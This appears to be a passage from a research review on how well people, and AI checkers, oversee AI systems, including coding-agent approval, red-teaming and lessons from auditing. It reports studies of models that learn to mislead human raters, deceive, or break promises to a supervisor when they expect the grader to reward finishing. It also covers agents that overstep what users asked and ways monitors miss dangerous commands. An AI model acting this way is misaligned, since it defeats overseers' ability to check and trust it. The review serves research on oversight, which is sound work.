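Consultancy is a weak baseline in those experiments because the adviser is wrong half the time. Recchia and colleagues argue that people who oversee a real AI will usually know which answer it prefers, and will know that it is usually right. A fairer comparison lets the adviser choose its own answer. In 2025, they knew of no published experiment in which human judges of a modern model did better with an oversight method than with this kind of adviser.

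Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed the data of Bowman and colleagues. On the factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were significantly less likely to answer correctly, in both the original data and a replication. This would be odd if cross-examining the model helped. They suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

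An example with invented numbers shows how well this can work. Suppose a person and a model answer 100 questions with four options each. The person knows the answers to 40 and can only guess at the other 60.

| | Right, of the 40 she knows | Right, of the 60 she doesn't know | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Model alone | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| She answers what she knows and accepts the model's answer to the rest | 40 | 36 | 76 |

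Together, she and the model score far higher than either does alone, although she has checked none of its answers. The gain comes entirely from the 16 questions that only she could answer. If a newer model correctly answers every question she can, plus 54 of the other 60, it scores 94 alone, and she can add nothing by this method.

The reanalysis doesn't prove that participants behaved this way. People probably talk longer about questions they find hard, and they would get more of those wrong in any case. The explanation also doesn't fit the questions about long texts, as Recchia and colleagues acknowledge. But the reanalysis means the best-known early success may have had little to do with people's ability to spot a model's errors.

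### Arguments for both answers

Recchia and colleagues chose questions that few people can answer, to remove the advantage of prior knowledge. The questions were about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. In their first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions alone, chatted with a 2023 OpenAI model for as long as they liked, then answered again. Participants knew the model was right most of the time. It had correctly answered exactly three of each person's four questions when asked directly beforehand.

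Half the participants first read two arguments written by a model, one for each answer. The idea comes from psychology studies in which people who considered the opposite view showed less confirmation bias.

Participants were right 55 percent of the time on their own and 71 percent after talking to the model. They would have been right 75 percent of the time if they had accepted the model's original answers, and this four-point difference was statistically significant.

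| The model's original answer | Questions | Participants ended up right |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 576 | About 82% |
| Wrong | 192 | 37.5% |
| All | 768 | 71% |

Participants gave the right answer to 72 questions that the model had got wrong, but failed to give the right answer to about 103 that the model had got right. Even the figure of 72 overstates their skill. In 20 of those cases, the model switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. The rest were mostly luck or slips.

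People who read both arguments moved less toward the model's answer, and they were right more often when it was wrong. Overall, they scored 73 percent, compared with 69 percent for the others, but that difference could be due to chance. An overall gain is hard to detect because the model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions. A 16-point gain on those questions alone would raise the overall score by only four points. The study gives some evidence that the arguments reduce over-reliance, but not enough to say whether they are worth reading.

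Catching contradictions may also stop working. A model that is consistently wrong, or that deceives people competently, gives them no contradictions to catch.

### Research that made people surer

Participants in the first study spent about seven minutes on each question and could not look anything up. The 106 British freelancers in the second study had much better conditions. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question, and earned at least $840. They gave a probability for each option before seeing GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and after doing their research. GPT-4 was again right 75 percent of the time.

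Half of the participants also received GPT-4's own list of things to look up. One question was which of two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" was better. The translations differed by a single word, which according to GPT-4 meant "cry" in one and "scream" in the other. The list included both words.

Participants with the list of suggestions were right 73 percent of the time and those without it 74 percent, so both groups did about as well as if they had accepted every answer. The first 67 participants did slightly worse with the list than without it. The list made no difference for the other 39, who had clearer instructions and a $15 bonus for almost every right answer. Experts had judged only about 40 percent of the suggestions likely to help, so the list may simply have sent people in unhelpful directions.

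Researching GPT-4's answer made participants more confident in it, even when it was wrong and even with the bonus. They became less confident in wrong answers than in right ones, so they learned something from the research. But a long wrong answer usually contains many true statements. Someone who checks five statements and finds them all correct may become more confident in the conclusion, even though the error is in a sixth. Recchia and colleagues regard this as confirmation bias. It resembles the finding that people who searched online about false news articles became more likely to believe them.

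Ten more people did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73 percent, the same as people who had the model's help. Two of them scored 89.6 and 87.5 percent, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main study, while two others did very badly. The group is too small for a firm conclusion, but the results suggest that some people can check such answers well, and that seeing the AI's answer first may make them worse at it.

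### How often people are right when the AI is wrong

Combining people with an AI can help only if the people sometimes get right what the AI gets wrong. A 2024 review of 106 experiments, which Recchia and colleagues summarize, found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better when people outperformed the AI and worse when the AI outperformed people.

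Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, looked for complementarity in 1,886 questions and cases from nine existing tests covering expert knowledge, fact-checking, long documents and the detection of deception. The AI was GPT-5 mini, and the more than 420 participants were recruited online without being selected for expertise. The researchers left out one test because it was too easy for the AI. On the 952 items used to measure the results, a majority vote of people was right 49.9 percent of the time and the AI was right 68.9 percent of the time.

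They then used the AI's answer when the AI was confident and the people's answer otherwise, much as Jain and colleagues had done with sentences from Bard. This raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, or about four items, to 69.3 percent. They acknowledge that their study was far too small to establish a gain of that size.

People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 percent of items, so even a perfect rule for choosing between them would have reached only about 78 percent accuracy. The rule used fell far short of that because the AI was often just as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the deception items, its confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. This is discouraging for using the AI's confidence to decide which cases people review, since an overseer would most want to see the cases in which the AI has missed a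 deception.

Xu and colleagues also tried to help people with the items on which the AI was least confident. In one condition, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, about the same as the AI's own 37.7 percent. The improvement came mostly from people agreeing with the AI when its main answer was right. They gained 17.4 points on those items and 5.3 points on items where its main answer was wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance.

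When participants saw two candidate answers, they tended to settle on the first and discount the second, even when the second was right. The suggestions helped most when they saved people work, for example by giving them one idea to check in a long text. On tedious items, people were more likely to use a wrong suggestion as a shortcut.

### Splitting a case into parts

In another condition, the AI divided each item into smaller questions, about nine on average, and answered them. It sent the roughly 20% it was least sure of to people, then combined all the answers into a conclusion. The hope is that a person who can't judge a whole item can still settle part of it.

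Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long documents and by 10 on fact-checking, but fell by 42 on a test of graduate-level science. Each figure comes from a small number of items, so only the general pattern deserves much weight.

Splitting the items made no difference on any of the three deception tests. For example, an overseer might have to decide whether an AI is behaving suspiciously when it gives gardening advice while secretly pursuing another aim. The model that split up such conversations produced questions about gardening, all of which people could answer correctly without considering whether the AI was deceiving anyone.

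Yet people may add the most when the task is to detect deception. On one of these tests they did as well as the AI but made different mistakes. People noticed attempts to manipulate somebody, while the AI noticed technical threats. On another, people recognized signs familiar from everyday fraud, and the AI caught sabotage hidden in routine operations. Xu and colleagues therefore think that a better way of choosing which cases to send to people could still produce larger gains, though they have not yet found one.

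### Testing a shopping assistant

People also look for faults that nobody has pointed out to them. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 students audited an AI shopping assistant by trying to make it misbehave, for instance by getting it to recommend a supplement as a substitute for a diabetes drug.

Each student worked for 12 minutes without AI help and 12 minutes with three AI agents, in either order. One agent suggested messages to send. A second, the detector, read the conversation and named any failure and its severity. A third drafted the report.

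With help from the agents, the average share of a student's messages that produced a failure rose from 4.0 to 14.2 percent. Students also tried a wider range of tactics. Even the messages they wrote themselves produced failures more often when they had the agents (12.9 percent, compared with 4.4 percent without), perhaps because they had learned from the agents' suggestions. A few students said the suggestions had narrowed their thinking. About half of the students produced no failures in either session.

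So the agents helped people find problems. What happened to the students' judgment afterward is less encouraging.

| | Without agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 248 | 310 |
| Messages that produced a failure | 11 | 51 |
| Exchanges students rated high or critical in severity | 35 (14%) | 133 (43%) |
| Median length of report | 16 words | 52 words |

The detector reported a failure in 275 of the 310 exchanges. Students entered the same type of failure in 264 of those cases and the same severity in 222. They submitted 150 of the 160 drafted reports without changing a word.

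Agreement alone doesn't show over-reliance, because the detector might have been right. But Park and colleagues counted only 51 successful attacks among the 310 messages. Unless they used a much stricter standard than the detector, most of its 275 reports were false alarms, and the students passed them on. Some students noticed that it reported too much, yet they rarely corrected it.

The students had 12 minutes, no client and no reputation at stake, so a professional tester might read the drafts more carefully. One student reported feeling closer to the reports on self-written prompts and not thinking much about the others. Similarly, the auditors followed up fewer red flags in charts they had inherited. A company that received these reports would see longer write-ups and four times as many serious findings, and could easily conclude that its testers had become more careful.

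### Approving what an agent does

Coding agents are AI programs that write software and act on a developer's computer. Before some actions, such as running a command or opening a file, the agent stops and asks for permission. Millions of people now supervise an AI part-time by answering these requests.

Some of a coding agent's actions leave no trace in the finished code, so checking the code is not enough. For example, an agent asked to repair a failing test might read a file of passwords, and the repaired test would look the same. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use such agents. Of these, 64 percent said they often approved at least one kind of action without looking at it closely. The figure was 61 percent among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, not significantly lower than among the rest.

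Knowing the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70 percent often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how much people used agents. Developers who let agents do more may also run into more problems, so the difference probably doesn't mean that hearing about problems makes developers careless. Developers who inspected code changes line by line were more careful about four kinds of action, including reading secret files and running destructive commands. Developers reported all of this about themselves, and people may not notice how little attention they pay.

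*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that, in actual use, people approve 97 percent of the coding agent's permission requests but reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes. Anthropic takes the 97 percent as a sign that many people approve requests without reading them.

### What an approval rate can show

Most of the requests are routine, and a perfect supervisor should approve them. An approval rate of 97 percent would be alarming if many were dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 10,000 requests are dangerous, and that two developers also reject some harmless ones because they want the work done differently.

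| | Attentive developer | Inattentive developer |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests rejected, of 100 | 90 | 14 |
| Harmless requests rejected, of 9,900 | 210 | 286 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Dangerous requests approved | 10 | 86 |

Both approve 97 percent of requests, but the second lets through more than eight times as many dangerous ones. When only one request in 100 is dangerous, the approval rate is almost useless as a measure of vigilance, because catching every dangerous request instead of none changes it by only one percentage point.

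The comparison with plans doesn't settle the matter either. Developers often reject a plan because they prefer a different design, not because they see danger, though these rejections do show that they don't approve everything. It is just as hard to infer what people want from repeated approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, warns designers that repeated approval may reflect fatigue. An agent that stops asking about a type of command because someone has approved it 20 times may be acting on a preference that person never had.

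Anthropic measured the vigilance of 1,053 paid testers as they worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

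This result is much better evidence of inattention than the 97 percent figure, but it may still understate how attentive developers are. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a file was destroyed, and the rule for checking gave them little reason to read carefully. Anthropic also published the result to justify letting an automated check replace most requests for approval, a change that is easier to defend if people review badly.

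The decline over a session fits the research on rare targets. But people who reach 50 requests quickly may also be those who approve fastest, so reviewing more requests may not explain the whole drop from 17 to 5 percent.

### Experienced users

People who have used an agent for longer let it do more without asking. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports figures from a February 2026 study by Anthropic. New users approved everything in advance in about 20 percent of their sessions, while users with about 750 previous sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9 percent of its work steps, compared with 5 percent for new users.

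Complacency is too simple an explanation for this. Developers who approve everything in advance have to interrupt the agent to stop it, so some of their interruptions merely replace the refusals they would have made when approving each action. Experienced users may also have learned when to step in. But users can interrupt only what they notice, and an agent can delete a file faster than they can read the command. People who dislike an agent also tend to give it up long before their 750th session, so the experienced users may have been more trusting from the start.

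### Rules that people write for themselves

If people tire of permission requests, they could decide in advance what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Ting Yan, 2026) tested this on 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised the same simulated agent through a day of email and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. Yan knew which seven these were, so the results can distinguish mistaken approvals from appropriate ones, unlike an overall approval rate.

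One group decided on every action. For a second group, an AI let eight ordinary actions through and referred the other ten to them, including all seven that went too far. A third group set four rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Who decided | Requests about the seven actions that people approved | Share of those actions carried out |
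|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 40% | 40% |
| The user, after an AI had passed routine actions | 46% | 46% |
| The user's own rules | 67% | 60% |

People who wrote their own rules had the least protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then said yes two-thirds of the time. Their rules did reduce the average number of requests from 18 to about 11. Yan did not establish why they approved more. They may have felt that a request covered by their own rule was already under control. Recruitment may also explain some of the difference, because later participants all went into this group.

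Approving one of the seven actions wasn't necessarily a mistake. A traveler may be glad that her agent called the airport to confirm the flight, and at least 84 percent of each group allowed that call. Far fewer people approved public posts about the trip.

The AI's screening made each request that reached a person more likely to be one that went too far. People who decided on every action saw 18 requests, and seven of them went too far. In the screened group, the AI removed routine requests, leaving ten that included the same seven. A supervisor who knew this should have been much more suspicious of each request, yet people in the screened group approved slightly more of the seven than people who decided on every action.

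## How far findings about auditors apply to overseeing AI

Testers who approved dangerous commands late in a long session look a lot like auditors who no longer read the invoices their software has cleared. To get from this resemblance to a prediction about AI oversight takes an argument with four steps:

1. Tools change how auditors doubt, in ways that researchers have measured.
2. The causes are general: the cost of checking, ownership, rare errors, false alarms and rewards.
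3. People who oversee AI with AI help face the same causes.
4. So their checking will weaken in the same ways, and the same safeguards will help.

The audit evidence gives critics good reason to doubt that tools simply make auditors less skeptical. Auditors doubted a tool less than a colleague in one experiment, but doubted an AI more than a human specialist in another. Most of these results come from one short case each, and real audits seem to have improved where firms invested in AI. The argument needs only the narrower claim that a tool can lead people to catch fewer of the errors it misses, even while they catch more errors overall. But the clearest evidence for that claim comes from the students Skitka studied, not from auditors, so the argument's first step is weaker than it looks.

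The second step may also be too broad. Baggage screeners and radiologists miss more faults when faults are rare, and people in a maze check more when checking is easy. But the evidence on ownership and rewards comes from audits, where staff have time budgets and supervisors who judge them by results. Professionals seem to have learned their response to rewards at work. An AI developer could teach its staff the same response by rating them on cases closed, but it doesn't have to rate them that way.

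The third step is where the argument is most likely to fail, because AI overseers differ from auditors in at least five ways.

### Knowing less than the system

An audit senior usually understands an invoice at least as well as the software that cleared it, but an AI overseer may understand the work less well than both the system that did it and the assistant that checked it. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that AI judges found some misbehavior that seemed imperceptible to the people using its models. Users do notice some problems, since conversations in which the user's mood had soured were about twice as likely to contain violations of the company's rules for its models, but they don't complain about problems they can't see.

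Telling such an overseer to be more skeptical changes her threshold for objecting but not her ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose her sensitivity, d′, is 0.5, compared with about 2 for the reviewer in the earlier example, and 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong.

| | Wrong answers rejected, of 50 | Right answers rejected, of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Reluctant to object | 11 | 95 |
| More willing to object | 25 | 285 |

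To catch 14 more wrong answers, she has to reject 190 more right ones.

Auditors are sometimes in this position too. Few could value a bank's loans or a drilling patent without help, so they rely on specialists. The experiments on those estimates are therefore a better guide to AI oversight than the ones on invoices or sales charts. But even in the loan experiment, the auditor could see that the bank had used only the two most favorable indices, and an AI overseer may have no such clue.

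### Blind spots in common

An audit firm's software and the client's bookkeeper have little in common, so they have no special reason to make the same mistakes. But an AI assistant might make the same mistakes as the AI it checks, because the two may have learned from much the same text.

One way to measure the overlap is error consistency, which compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance:

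k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models are each right on 90 percent of items. If their errors were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of items (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If the actual figure is 91 percent, k is 0.5. The second model is then right on 45 of every 100 items that the first gets wrong, compared with 90 if their errors were independent.

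Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure and found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, and that AI judges favor models similar to themselves. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51 versus 41 percent). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

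Models from different companies can make the same mistakes too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared a classifier called Jev with language models from three vendors on work that people had already graded. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0 percent of the time, compared with an expected 50.3 percent if their errors had been independent. Passing Jev's uncertain cases to one of these language models, which cost far more to run, improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge. Some of this overlap may reflect a shared grading style, because Jev and the language models mostly gave lower marks than the human graders did. Even so, agreement between two AI tools is weaker evidence that an answer is correct than an overseer might think.

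### Training that rewards passing review

A dishonest bookkeeper can learn which invoices an auditor queries, but he has only a few chances a year to do so. An AI model can produce thousands of answers during training, which reinforces whatever the reviewer approves, so the model can learn what gets past her without anyone intending to deceive her.

In the best-known experiment on this, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long stories or to write programs. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or training on people's ratings. During training, a model that imitated human ratings scored the answers about stories. The programs were scored on two easy tests, because people who check code tend to write only a few simple ones. Then 45 people judged answers from before and after the training,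 with three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

| Task and source of the training score | Change in share of answers approved | Wrong answers accepted, before training | Wrong answers accepted, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general ratings | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, ratings of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

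The model's answers were barely more accurate than before training. The judges were still making an effort, since they used the full three minutes on questions and spent slightly more time on programs from the trained model than on those from the untrained one. One program from the trained model passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent of the full set but often failed the first test a judge tried.

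Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found serious flaws in that study's setup. The model that scored the answers was not given the story the questions were about. The model in training was given so little of it that in more than 85 percent of cases nobody could have worked out the answer. It had little chance of learning to answer correctly, so it learned to give answers that sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues restored the full stories and used a newer model in one of the three settings, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. They did not repeat the human part of the study, and they accept that training on human approval can give models an incentive to mislead.

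Because of this criticism, the sizes in the table are a poor guide to ordinary training. But scalable oversight is meant to solve the same problem of a scorer that can't tell whether an answer is true. The resemblance is only partial, because a more capable model might have the information to answer correctly even when its overseer doesn't, and could then learn to do so.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines what models learn to aim for, using versions of OpenAI's o3 that were saved at different points in reinforcement learning and had no safety training. The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader (the automated process that scores the model's work) that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed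 these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish its task only by breaking that promise.

| Saved version | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader would reward. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks, though it was clear on some coding tasks and mixed on others. The models were unreleased, and the grader was software. A model that learned to please human reviewers in the same way would be honest mainly where it expected them to check.

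An overseer's catch rate can fall even if she is as careful as ever, which matters for the comparison with auditors. Suppose she catches 80 percent of obvious errors and 10 percent of subtle ones. If a larger share of the errors become subtle, she will catch a smaller share overall.

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 66 | 34 |
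| Training removes most obvious errors | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Training also adds subtle errors | 10 | 60 | 14 | 56 |

In the second row, she catches a third of the errors instead of two-thirds, yet fewer errors get through. In the third row, more get through, although the model makes fewer errors in total. She never lost her skepticism, so trying to restore it would not fix either drop in her catch rate.

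### Volume

An auditor can read 150 of 12,000 invoices, but people see a far smaller share of what a widely used AI does. IT Brief Australia describes how OpenAI monitors its own coding agents. An AI reads the whole record of each session, including the agent's reasoning, and people see only the sessions that appear problematic. Less than 0.1 percent of the traffic goes unmonitored, but that figure doesn't measure how many problems the monitor misses.

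Greater volume makes omission errors more important, but it doesn't make sampling harder. If reviewers find no errors in a random sample of 300 answers, the error rate is probably below about 1 percent, whether the system gave ten thousand answers or ten million. But 1 percent of ten million is 100,000 wrong answers. To show that a disastrous answer occurs less than once in a million, reviewers would need to check about three million randomly chosen answers and find no disastrous ones, which would take 100,000 hours at two minutes each.

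AI systems with nearly the same accuracy can also need different amounts of human review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems on 750 questions about patients' medical records. Two of them were right 72.8 and 72.5 percent of the time. To reach 76 percent reliability with human help, the first needed people to review 39.2 percent of its cases and the second 29.6 percent. Over 100,000 cases, a hospital using the first system would need 9,600 more reviews.

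### Liability and later discovery

An audit firm signs its opinion, regulators may inspect the file, and a restatement or bankruptcy can expose a mistake years later. In the study by Wen and colleagues, people who judged answers to questions about stories earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. Extra work that made a judge 10 percentage points more likely to be right therefore earned 15 cents more on average. Few AI raters hear that an answer they approved was wrong, so they learn little about how often to check.

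On balance, most AI raters have less reason to check than auditors do, though some overseers have a lot to lose, such as a developer whose agent can delete her files. Threatening to hold raters responsible has little effect if nobody will discover their errors. Liability doesn't always improve checking either, since auditors who fear a poor evaluation may avoid checks that are likely to find nothing.

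The five differences mostly support the prediction that overseers will miss errors, but they weaken the claim that overseers will miss them for the same reasons auditors do. Low stakes and large volumes make the auditors' problems worse. Ignorance, shared blind spots and training against the reviewer would cause even a perfectly skeptical overseer to miss errors.

### Replacing tired people with AI checkers

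One reply is that none of this will matter for long, because AI can do the checking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for what happens when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In the company's test, paid testers rejected 13.6 percent of the planted dangerous commands. According to Hyrax, an automated classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands, and its performance did not decline over a session. Anthropic says the automated check matched or beat manual review on every measure the company tested.

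For clearly dangerous commands, this is a strong case. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and people who rejected commands at the testers' rate would have caught only about 16 of those, even if their misses were independent of the classifier's. But the testers had little at stake, and a command that destroys files is easier to recognize than a subtly wrong answer.

AI checkers also defer to tools. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had 11 model configurations from four vendors look for security flaws in code. Each piece of code came in a flawed version and a repaired one, with notes supposedly from a scanning tool. In some notes, a safety check was falsely listed as present in the flawed version or missing from the repaired one. The researchers compared each false note with true notes about the same lines.

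False assurances did more harm than false alarms. One DeepSeek model found 75 percent of the flaws with true notes and 64 percent with false assurances, and four of seven models added later lost 13 to 19 points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. The DeepSeek model correctly cleared 79 percent of repaired code with false alarms, up from 67 percent, apparently because it looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. It disputed at least 80 percent of false alarms but perhaps as few as 28 percent of false assurances.

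The model could usually have caught the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it only to verify the notes, it refuted 76 percent of the false assurances and 79 percent of the false alarms. So a checker without fatigue or budget pressure can still stop looking once a tool reports that the work is done. No audit experiment has given auditors a false assurance from an AI.

Of the remedies, the cheap ones mostly failed:

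- Rewording assurances as claims to verify raised detection under false assurances from 64 to 82 percent at first. On new code, the gain shrank to 7 points and could have been chance.
- Printing the line of code that contradicted a note made no difference, much as people seldom use the links under an AI's answer.
- Having the model decide before it saw the notes gained only about 5 points against false assurances, although it helped the model use true notes.
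- Checking each note in a separate step, then showing the reviewer which ones the code contradicted, raised detection from 54 to 66 percent in a test planned in advance. A second model gained 6 points, which could be chance.

The separate check works because checking the code can show conclusively whether a note is true. An AI that checks a forecast of loan losses has no evidence as conclusive as the code.

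AI checkers respond to social pressure differently from auditors. Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, gave 12 model settings the role of an audit senior who estimates a company's reserves. Someone then disagreed with the estimate without offering new evidence. The average estimate shifted significantly in nine settings when an engagement partner disagreed, in seven when a colleague did, and in seven when an outside reviewer did. When the client's finance chief called the estimate too high, the GPT-6 models and the two larger Claude models never lowered it. A hint of promotion made models less likely to revise their estimates, and their responses often described the hint as a threat to their independence.

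An AI checker may resist a client better than a person would, yet still yield to a partner who offers no argument. Wang recommends that firms accept a revised judgment only when someone supplies new evidence. Replacing people with AI removes fatigue, but someone must still decide whether the AI checker works well, and that person will see its failures even more rarely.

### Which safeguards carry over

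The last step of the argument depends on the assumption that a safeguard that works on auditors will also work on overseers who share their weakness. But many safeguards only make a reviewer look more carefully, which does little good if she can't judge what she sees. For example, she may only be guessing if she has to decide before seeing the AI's answer, and she may not know what the evidence supports if she sees it without a verdict. A defender of the argument can reply that other safeguards require less of her. She can refuse to approve something she doesn't understand and pass it to an expert, and a memo that makes her feel responsible could encourage her to do so.

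Some safeguards, such as paying reviewers for accuracy, measuring false alarms and using the method of Chatrath and colleagues, also require cases with known answers. Until the system outperforms every available expert, a developer can use questions that experts have answered, as Recchia and colleagues did. Planting errors solves part of this problem, because the person who plants an error knows where it is even if she could never have found it. But a model that has learned in training to pass review may make errors unlike any that people think to plant.

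| Safeguard | Needs known right answers? | If the overseer can't judge the evidence | Should it transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People read everything the AI has sorted | No | Fails | Only for small, high-stakes sets |
| AI as a hidden extra reader | To set its cutoff | Raises doubts that she can't settle | Yes, if its errors differ |
| Outside inspection | No | Works if inspectors know more | Probably |
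| Deciding first | No | Fails | Yes, for work she can judge |
| Evidence without a verdict | No | Fails | Yes, for less practiced raters |
| Easily checked explanations | No | Can make a claim checkable | Yes, where they exist |
| Arguments for both answers | No | Works only if true arguments persuade more | Uncertain |
| Counterarguing | No | Adds doubt without direction | Uncertain |
| More detail about the AI's evidence | No | May make wrong advice persuasive | Poorly |
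| Self-affirmation | No | Does not help her judge | Only for experts who feel threatened |
| Accountability and nudges | To judge accuracy | May make her defer | Weakly, if errors stay hidden |
| Higher pay for accuracy | Yes | Fails | Only for checkable work |
| General warnings | No | Make her reject right answers too | Weakly |
| Warnings at the moment of a suspected error | To test the monitor | She can still stop or ask an expert | Yes, if the monitor's errors differ |
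| Practice with a tool that fails | Yes | Teaches caution, not judgment | Partly |
| Varying how much the tool detects | No | Fails | Untested |
| Planted errors | Yes, but planting supplies them | Still measures what she misses | Yes, as a measurement |
| Random rechecks | No, but an expert must find them | Fails unless an expert rechecks | Yes, except for very rare disasters |
| Independent second review | No | Two people may make the same mistake | Only with a more expert reviewer |
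| A memo on how a colleague built the check | No | She can still report a concern | Plausibly |
| Consistent rewards for justified checks | No | Supervisors must know which checks were justified | Plausibly |
| Fewer false alarms | Yes | Makes each alarm more informative | Yes |
| AI that gives hints, not answers | To choose good hints | Builds ability slowly | Yes, for training staff |
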